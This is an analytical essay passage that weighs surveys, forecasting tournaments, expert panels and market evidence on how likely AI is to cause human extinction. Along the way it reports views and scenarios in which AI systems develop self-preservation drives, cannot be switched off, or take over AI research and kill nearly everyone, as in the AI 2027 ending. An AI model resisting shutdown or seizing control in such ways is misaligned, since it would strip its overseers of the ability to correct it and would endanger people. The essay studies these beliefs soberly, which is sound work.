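Persuasion experiments measure how far opinions shift, but an outsider also needs to know what different groups of experts believe. The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the poll with the music decoy. Since 2016 it has run four surveys asking researchers who have published at leading AI venues what they expect. Its most general question about catastrophe asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares, who adapted this question for their Harvard audience, give the 2023 results. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 using answers from December 2024.

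Other pollsters have asked other groups similar questions. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed their invitees. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of American adults. The Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* describes a Public First poll for Politico in the United States, Canada and four European countries.

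| Group | What they judged | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 2,778 (15% of those invited), of whom 1,321 got this question | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI authors, December 2024 | The same | 2,052 (10% of those invited), of whom AI Impacts analysed 1,580 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 who let the organisers share their answers | Median 25%, mean 34% |
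| American adults, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 1,770 | 53% "somewhat" or "very" likely |
| Adults in six countries, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | Over 2,000 per country | 55–65% at least "moderate" |

The median for AI authors doubled between the two editions, but the mean rose by only two points, and their opinions probably changed much less than the median did. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5 percent until about half of them say 10 or more, then jump to 10. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51 percent did across all wordings combined.

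The safety leaders' figure is hard to compare with the others because their question included nuclear war and pandemics. One of them put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and not necessarily bad. The organisers had also invited people who already worked on these risks, so their answers don't show how many people who know the arguments are worried. The estimates that reach the news often come from an even narrower group. smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. The nonprofit that made the films found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative.

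Members of the public look more alarmed than AI researchers, but a "moderate" risk could mean 2 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. Across the six countries, only 12 percent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and in each country between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none. Public First also began polling five days after Coxon's resignation, when the subject was getting heavy news coverage. The public is also more pessimistic about AI in general. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. People with such low expectations could tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity without relying on Carlsmith's premises.

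AI researchers may also have become more worried since December 2024. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 percent found it somewhat plausible. Either figure could be off by nine points through chance alone, and a "major risk" may be far less severe than extinction.

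### How wording changes the answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, did take part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) add in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for such forecasts treats them as if they had special access to the answer.

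AI Impacts' own results suggest these critics have a point. It randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One version asked only about catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer to that version in 2023 was 10 percent, twice the median for the general version, although losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, and round numbers exaggerate the gap. But if researchers had worked out their estimates carefully, the narrower question would have produced the lower figure.

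Researchers' answers about timing are much more inconsistent. In the 2024 edition, they gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Because they aren't, someone who believes that AI will soon transform the economy and a sceptic can each quote a date from the same survey to support their view.

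In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI, rather than to make forecasts. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent who named malicious use, 10 percent misuse, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent jobs. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk. In the same survey, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI at least matched its risks.

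Half of AI authors give catastrophe a 10 percent chance, but hardly any of them worry about it most. These answers are compatible partly because the questions differ. A person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see some chance of disaster. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 percent thought very advanced AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. People may also name the harm they see most often instead of the worst one they can imagine.

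Still, anyone sure of a one-in-ten chance of extinction would find it hard to worry more about misinformation, so many of the 10 percent estimates are probably guesses that respondents hold with little confidence and seldom think about. The 2024 respondents' preferences about the pace of AI development fit this reading, since 34 percent wanted it faster and 34 percent slower. But O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they infer from the 3 percent that researchers see AI as a "normal technology", because a researcher who wrote "misinformation" could have put the risk of extinction at zero or at 10 percent.

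More specific questions would help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes each level of severity in terms of physical harm, damage to infrastructure and financial loss, and asks how likely each level is within five years. This makes it more likely that experts who give different answers disagree about what will happen rather than about what "catastrophe" means.

### Who does not answer

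Most researchers invited to take AI Impacts' surveys never reply, and if the worried ones reply more often, the figures are too high. Dietterich, a critic, didn't take part because of the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't respond either. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and she suspects that junior people who get less email are overrepresented. Critics also point out that organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement whose members worry a lot about AI, have helped fund AI Impacts.

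Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation describes the subject only as the future of AI progress, so few people can know in advance that there will be questions about extinction. AI Impacts pays respondents, which attracts people who have no interest in the subject. About 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so people rarely quit because of the extinction questions. Some groups reply less often, but the differences don't all bias the results in the same direction. For example, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates.

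In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among AI authors would be roughly 34 percent, and if they were three times as likely, roughly 26 percent. A threefold difference is hard to believe when the invitation doesn't mention risk. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey isn't better protected against this bias. They offered no payment, and the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4 percent of the people they had invited.

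Among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, Grace found a median of 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that committed worriers aren't responsible for the headline figure. It also weakens the figure as expert testimony, because if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may depend more on how the question is asked than on anything they know about AI.

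Some gaps in the sample could matter more now than they used to. Portfolio notes that frontier companies publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* suggests many of them are worried, but the engineers who didn't sign it may be calmer than the average academic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of another bias in predictions about the speed of progress, since people optimistic about what a field can achieve may be more likely to work in it.

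Grace says that the forecasts refute the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, but she doesn't claim that they are reliable. The surveys support her claim, and no plausible amount of non-response would change that. But an outsider can't use them to determine whether the risk is 1 percent or 10.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field's survey of 111 experts is much smaller, but he asked what they thought of particular arguments and how well they knew them. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10 percent replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Field chose the statements by collecting common objections from 42 of Gates's interviews with AI researchers.

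Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that misbehaves, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also want more advanced AI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

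These clusters show which opinions tend to go together, but they don't divide the field neatly into two camps. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Someone who thinks the risk is 2 percent but often hears it put at 50 percent could reasonably hold both views.

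The averages also suggest where safety researchers disagree with the other experts. Safety researchers averaged 3.71 on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, not far above academics (3.35) and people in industry (3.36). But they averaged only 1.29 on whether we can always turn off a misbehaving system, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. They were also much less inclined to say that human-level AI is too far away to worry about. So the dispute may be more about whether people could stop an AI system that tried to keep running, and how soon the question will arise, than about whether it would try. However, Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements.

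Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Sixty-three percent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, and 58 percent with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to say that the risk is overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

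That is a weak correlation. Its square implies that familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. With so few respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from nearly zero to about −0.4.

The safety researchers, about 9 percent of the sample, might even explain the whole correlation. If nearly all of them knew the term well, and knowing it was unrelated to opinions about risk among everyone else, the averages Field reports would still produce a correlation of about −0.2 for the whole sample. That correlation would reflect only the already known fact that safety researchers know the vocabulary of AI safety and worry about AI.

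People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37 percent knew the term even a little, so at least some of those who expected these drives had met the idea under another name or thought of it themselves.

### The reading experiment

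Field then randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three contained warnings. One was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies. The third was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth text, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, didn't mention extinction and served as a baseline. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

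Hardly anyone changed their opinions. Concern rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and readers of the alarming texts responded much like readers of the WIRED article. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that five minutes of reading converts a large share of experts.

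Field suggests that people may be defensive about their views, but some readers of the excerpt thought its reasoning was bad. One understood the argument but rejected a premise, complaining that the text extended a trend line without allowing for a plateau. The reader compared this to assuming that transistors will keep shrinking forever. Others may already have known everything in the excerpt.

### Does knowledge cause the worry, or worry the knowledge?

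Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, people who want to warn about AI would only have to explain themselves better. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, and a single survey can't distinguish the two explanations.

Suppose 1,000 researchers answer a survey. Of the 200 who know the arguments, 120 are worried (60 percent), and of the 800 who don't, 240 are worried (30 percent). If learning the arguments convinces people, perhaps 60 of the 200 were already worried, the same share as everyone else, and another 60 became worried after learning them. If worried people seek out the arguments, all 120 may have been worried from the start and nobody changed their mind. The same figures could also arise if students with friends in an AI safety group pick up both the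 terms and the worry from them, whatever the quality of the arguments.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to know what people thought before they met the arguments. In the example, either 60 or 120 of the 200 were worried at that point. Asking people afterwards is less reliable, because those who have changed their minds may misremember what they used to think. AI Impacts could instead survey the same authors in successive editions, to see whether those who read about AI safety in the meantime became more worried or had already given high estimates before they started reading. AI safety fellowships could survey all their applicants when they apply, then compare those they accepted with those they narrowly rejected a few years later. Both groups wanted to learn the arguments, so a difference between them would be better evidence that learning the arguments changes people's views.

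They would also need to find people who studied the case and left. Suppose another 100 researchers read the arguments closely, thought they were weak and took jobs in finance. Only 120 of the 300 people who had studied the case would then be worried, and that 40 percent is not much higher than the share among people who had never looked at it. A survey of safety researchers would miss all 100, while a survey of conference authors would include any who had stayed in machine learning. But some of those would have forgotten the terms and would be counted as unfamiliar with the case.

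The evidence so far suggests that learning the arguments has some effect, though perhaps a small or temporary one. Gates's interviews and the Harvard talk changed some minds, but Harvard attendees who had already heard a great deal were no more worried before the talk than newcomers were. Similarly, in AI Impacts' survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject had the same median answer as everyone else.

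Selection must also explain some of the concern among safety researchers. An outsider therefore shouldn't assume that sceptical engineers would change their minds if they read more, or that safety researchers have nothing to teach them. A more informative study would pay people who weren't worried and had no plans to join the field to study the case, and ask them for a probability before and after.

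## Forecasting records and market prices: outsiders who are paid to be right

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, recruited superforecasters to spend months discussing threats to humanity with people who studied those threats. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. Few of those recruited had careers that depended on whether AI is dangerous, and they could win money by being accurate or persuasive.

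### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Published accounts differ on whether these were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts or the reverse. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risks, gives the first breakdown, which must be right because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI.

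Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the procedure in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words.

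For events due by 2030, the organisers rewarded forecasters using an ordinary scoring rule, which penalises them more the further their probability is from what happens. For distant dates they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say, because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. They also asked teammates to vote for the most useful comments and explanations, and paid cash prizes to the winners.

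| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, first forecast | 0.5% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI, final forecast | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other natural causes | about 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts were gloomier about AI and nuclear war, where there are no past extinctions from which to estimate a base rate. The two groups agreed almost exactly about natural causes, where the distant past gives some idea of that rate.

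The organisers counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Billions of people living under the permanent control of machines wouldn't count, although Carlsmith would call that a catastrophe. Several teams argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in the Sahara. That is a good reason to give a low probability of extinction, but it doesn't show that losing control is unlikely.

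On AI extinction, the gap between the experts and the superforecasters fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. Only the experts moved closer, while the superforecasters moved slightly further away. The experts' figure went from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times. Karger doesn't put much weight on even this change, because news during the tournament might have made the experts less worried. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also gives dropout rates of 51 percent for experts and 19 percent for superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have differed from those who started.

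Some of the arguments made no progress. Karger recalls an expert who took a forecast from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that one random philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was himself worried about AI. McCluskey says he didn't notice any expert with substantial knowledge of machine learning. By his account, many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had disappointed people before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality.

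If McCluskey's team was typical, many of the superforecasters never worked through the case for catastrophe, so their doubts should count for less. The organisers had asked everyone to cover at least 15 questions, from pandemics to carbon capture, which left little time for each. But lack of time can't fully explain their doubts, since a later and much more focused debate between worried and sceptical forecasters also changed hardly any minds.

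Persuasion also didn't always move people towards the truth. On the cost of the largest AI experiment, the experts cut their median forecast from $10 billion to $180 million during the discussions, which brought them close to the superforecasters. By most estimates, companies have since spent more than $180 million on single training runs. An observer in 2022 might have taken the two groups' convergence as a sign that the process was working.

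The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The institute recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Their 3 percent estimate therefore reflects the views of people who study catastrophic risks more than those of AI researchers in general. Recruiting this way made sense for a contest in persuasion, which needs people who know the arguments, but it creates the same selection problem that makes agreement among safety researchers hard to interpret.

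Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement in participants' forecasts puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as Bayesians should. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that those most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

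That pattern is weaker evidence of bias than Karger and colleagues imply. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Their better evidence is that the worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Spending a lot of time with other worried people would explain that mistake, while a theory about future machines doesn't.

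### What the forecasters got right and wrong

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

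On AI, though, both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Three of the resolved questions were about scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

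| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. The four results all depend on how fast the same few companies improved their language models, so anyone who was wrong about that would probably miss all four. The combined ratio could therefore be as low as 3 or 4. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. A ratio of 3 or 4 still favours the experts, although they thought these outcomes unlikely, giving them an average probability of only 25 percent.

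The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI.

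We would expect this if people who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to specialise in it. An outsider who saw only the AI results might conclude that specialists deserve more trust than generalists, while the hydrogen results alone would suggest the opposite. Together, the results suggest that experts tend to expect change, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a field is about to advance quickly.

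Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple methods, predicting that nothing would change and extending the existing trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so a method with no understanding of the world could do well. This also helps explain why the two groups tied. Because predicting no change worked well on these questions, the results give little evidence about who will recognise a large change when it comes.

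The superforecasters may have been underrating AI even before the benchmarks resolved. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but Alexander points to a leaked figure of $63 million for GPT-4. In May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been released, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and they mostly didn't. Over roughly the same period, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, rose from 6 to 15 percent.

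### From short-range accuracy to the year 2100

The institute hoped that short-range results would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any long-range risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. If they had been more worried, an outsider would have had some reason to worry more.

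Because the correlation between forecasting accuracy and views on AI risk was near zero, neither side can use these track records to support its position. Good forecasters in the tournament held a wide range of views, so a sceptic can't say that they looked into AI risk and found nothing. Nor do the experts' better results on AI benchmarks show that their 3 percent estimate is right. A modest correlation could still exist, though. With 169 people, a true correlation of 0.1 would usually go undetected, and scores from only 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, which would make any real link even harder to see.

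The benchmark results do give a reason to revise one part of the superforecasters' reasoning. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. AGI here means AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as much as that would. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent. The same people had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225 percent. Among the experts who answered, the estimate rose from 2 percent to 6 percent.

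Even superforecasters who accept that powerful AI is coming put the risk at a sixth of the experts' figure. Someone who thinks these forecasters were too slow to recognise AI progress could raise the forecasters' estimate to about 1 percent for that reason. Going much higher would require showing that they are also wrong about what such systems would do, and a score on a mathematics test can't show that. Still, people who misjudged how capable the systems would become may also have misjudged how hard they would be to control, since they had even less evidence about that.

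As with Hubinger's forecast, survival would tell us almost nothing about who was right. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between the experts' 3 percent and the forecasters' 0.38 percent. If humanity survives to 2100, the observer should still give the experts' figure a 49 percent chance of being the right one. Alexander makes the same point in defence of the forecasters' honesty. He thinks the difference between such low numbers mattered too little for them to distort their answers for money or credibility.

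Numbers this small may also depend on how people express them. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. When it asked them again and showed them a list of events with known low probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest that remained, so these answers seem to have meant only "very unlikely".

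Karger doesn't know whether the same thing would happen with superforecasters or experts, because the institute hadn't tried it on them. Both groups are more used to probabilities, so the effect should be smaller, but it would have to be much smaller before an outsider could treat 0.38 percent as different in kind from 0.038 percent. The superforecasters still took the subject seriously despite their low estimate. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, they gave AI the largest share.

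The next questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent. If he has, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour will be 9. If he hasn't, it will be 0.91/0.99, or 0.92, which hardly counts against them. Bold forecasters gain a lot from being right about something unlikely and lose little from being wrong once, so an outsider should also ask how many such predictions they have made.

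### A panel that keeps forecasting

The tournament's forecasts stopped in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth wave, from April and May 2026.

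Superforecasters no longer predict slower AI progress than experts do. They expect that by 2028 AI systems will complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate, while experts expect this by 2030. The institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one level, so most people's views changed only modestly.

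Some of these people weren't in the tournament, so the comparison with 2022 is rough. But the superforecasters seem to have responded to evidence about capabilities, which weakens the complaint that they are too attached to the outside view to notice when something new is happening. Although they now expect AI to matter more, about 70 percent of them think its effect on the United States over the next twenty years will be positive, compared with 58 percent of experts.

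The forecasts may still be too low. The institute asked respondents to predict the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that any system would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast, and more than seven months remained for a system to exceed the other two.

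In the panel's longer forecasts, the median expert gives an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, expects it by 2050; superforecasters expect it by 2047. However, the institute asked whether more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which is a slightly different question. It also set a very high bar for AGI, which must beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. A footnote to the same results instead requires the system to beat the best human performance on most such tasks. Anyone who quotes "2050" as the experts' date for AGI should state which definition they are using.

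An earlier question led to a public dispute over the same difficulty. In its first wave, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and predicted what share of panelists would later choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23 percent for the rapid scenario. Critics objected to summaries that treated such answers as the probability of the scenario.

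The share of a panel that an expert expects to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose one expert is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23 percent of the panel will call rapid. Another sees a 23 percent chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both answer 23 percent, but only the second sees a substantial chance that AI will transform the world.

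The scenarios also didn't include one with less progress than the slow scenario, which already described AI that could automate basic research tasks and do fairly standard work in homes and factories. A sceptic who expected less would have been counted with people who expected exactly that. The panel's questions with a number and a date, like the one about METR's test, don't have these problems, so an outsider should give them more weight than the scenarios.

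### Scoring the insiders

The tournament's errors on AI were all in one direction, but that alone doesn't show that insiders who expected rapid progress were right. Some of them have published forecasts specific enough to check. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings they kill nearly everyone.

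In early 2026 the group behind the scenario graded its predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the quantities it could measure was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and that most of its less measurable predictions were on track. One measurable prediction was that AI agents would solve 85 percent of the problems in a standard software repair test by mid-2025. The best systems that summer solved about 75 percent.

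At 65 percent of the predicted speed, everything takes about one and a half times as long. In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario was published. At the slower pace, that would take 35 months and happen in the spring of 2028. This calculation assumes a constant pace, which the authors would reject because AI speeds up its own development in their scenario.

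It was an honest exercise, and the forecast was too early but reasonable. Kokotajlo had said at the time that 2027 was somewhat earlier than his own median. An outsider can take only so much from the grade, because the authors marked their own work and the predictions they marked were for less than a year ahead, when extending a trend is fairly safe. The tournament's participants had to forecast three years ahead, from before ChatGPT. The grade also covers only the opening of the story, not whether AI will then turn on people.

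Better-known insiders have clearly erred too, both by overestimating AI and by underestimating it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering questions about that example correctly.

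Two embarrassing quotations aren't a track record, and people choose such examples because they are embarrassing. An outsider would need a list of everything Hinton and LeCun have predicted, with dates and probabilities, and neither has published one. The tournament and the panel have an advantage over individual experts, however eminent, because their forecasters can't quietly leave out the questions they got wrong.

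### Cowen's challenge

Tournament prizes are small and a forecaster who is wrong about AI loses little, but an investor can lose a great deal. The economist Tyler Cowen has often challenged people who expect AI to destroy humanity to show they mean it by taking financial positions that fit their beliefs, such as betting against the market if they think disaster is near. He has also asked them to make their case in a formal model and publish it in peer-reviewed journals, as climate scientists do.

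It is reasonable to ask for a formal model, because its author has to state every assumption, and other people can then change one and see what happens to the result. Carlsmith partly meets this request by setting out six premises, but he reached their probabilities by judgement. A more mathematical version wouldn't remove that problem, because nobody has data from which to estimate how likely a superhuman system is to seek power. Climate models, by contrast, rest on physics that researchers can test against past temperatures. Those who think the risk is negligible haven't published such a model either, so the lack of one doesn't favour either side.

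When believers are asked to bet on their views, it is hard to know what position they should take. Betting against shares pays only if prices fall while the market is still open and the bettor is still alive. Someone who expects AI to enrich its makers for ten years and then kill everyone should buy shares in AI companies. High share prices are therefore hard to interpret. A valuation of more than a trillion dollars for Anthropic shows that investors expect it to sell an extremely profitable product, but ordinary technology companies have reached such values without transforming economic growth or endangering anyone.

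### What interest rates should show

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed a better test in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They argue that the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, should rise whether people expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. Either expectation gives people less reason to save, because they won't need the money later if they are soon rich and can't spend it if they are dead. When people want to save less and borrow more, lenders can charge more for loans.

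A standard formula from economics expresses this:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer to have things now), δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, growth is 2 percent and nobody expects extinction. The real rate is then 3 percent. If everyone became sure that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year, the rate would be 31 percent. If growth stayed at 2 percent but people thought there was a 10 percent chance of extinction every year, the rate would be 13 percent.

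When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, the American government could borrow for thirty years at a real rate below 2 percent. They concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI of either kind within that time. They suggested that anyone who disagreed could borrow at these low rates or bet that long-term bonds would fall in price. If the rest of the market later came to agree, that person would make a fortune.

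The examples with 31 and 13 percent make the test look more powerful than it is, because few insiders are that confident. The effect of more typical beliefs is much smaller:

| What everyone in the market believes | Added to the real interest rate on a ten-year loan |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years | 0.14 points |
| 10% chance of extinction within ten years | 1.1 points |
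| 10% chance that growth is 30% a year for the next ten years | about 1 point |
| 50% chance of extinction within ten years | 6.9 points |

The second and third rows are nearly the same because a bond is almost worthless to its owner in either case. The first row is the most relevant to the dispute about catastrophe. If every investor agreed that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone by 2100, the interest rate would rise by about a seventh of a percentage point, too little for economists to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing and central-bank policy. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect doom or explosive growth soon, but almost no evidence about whether they would accept the tournament experts' 3 percent.

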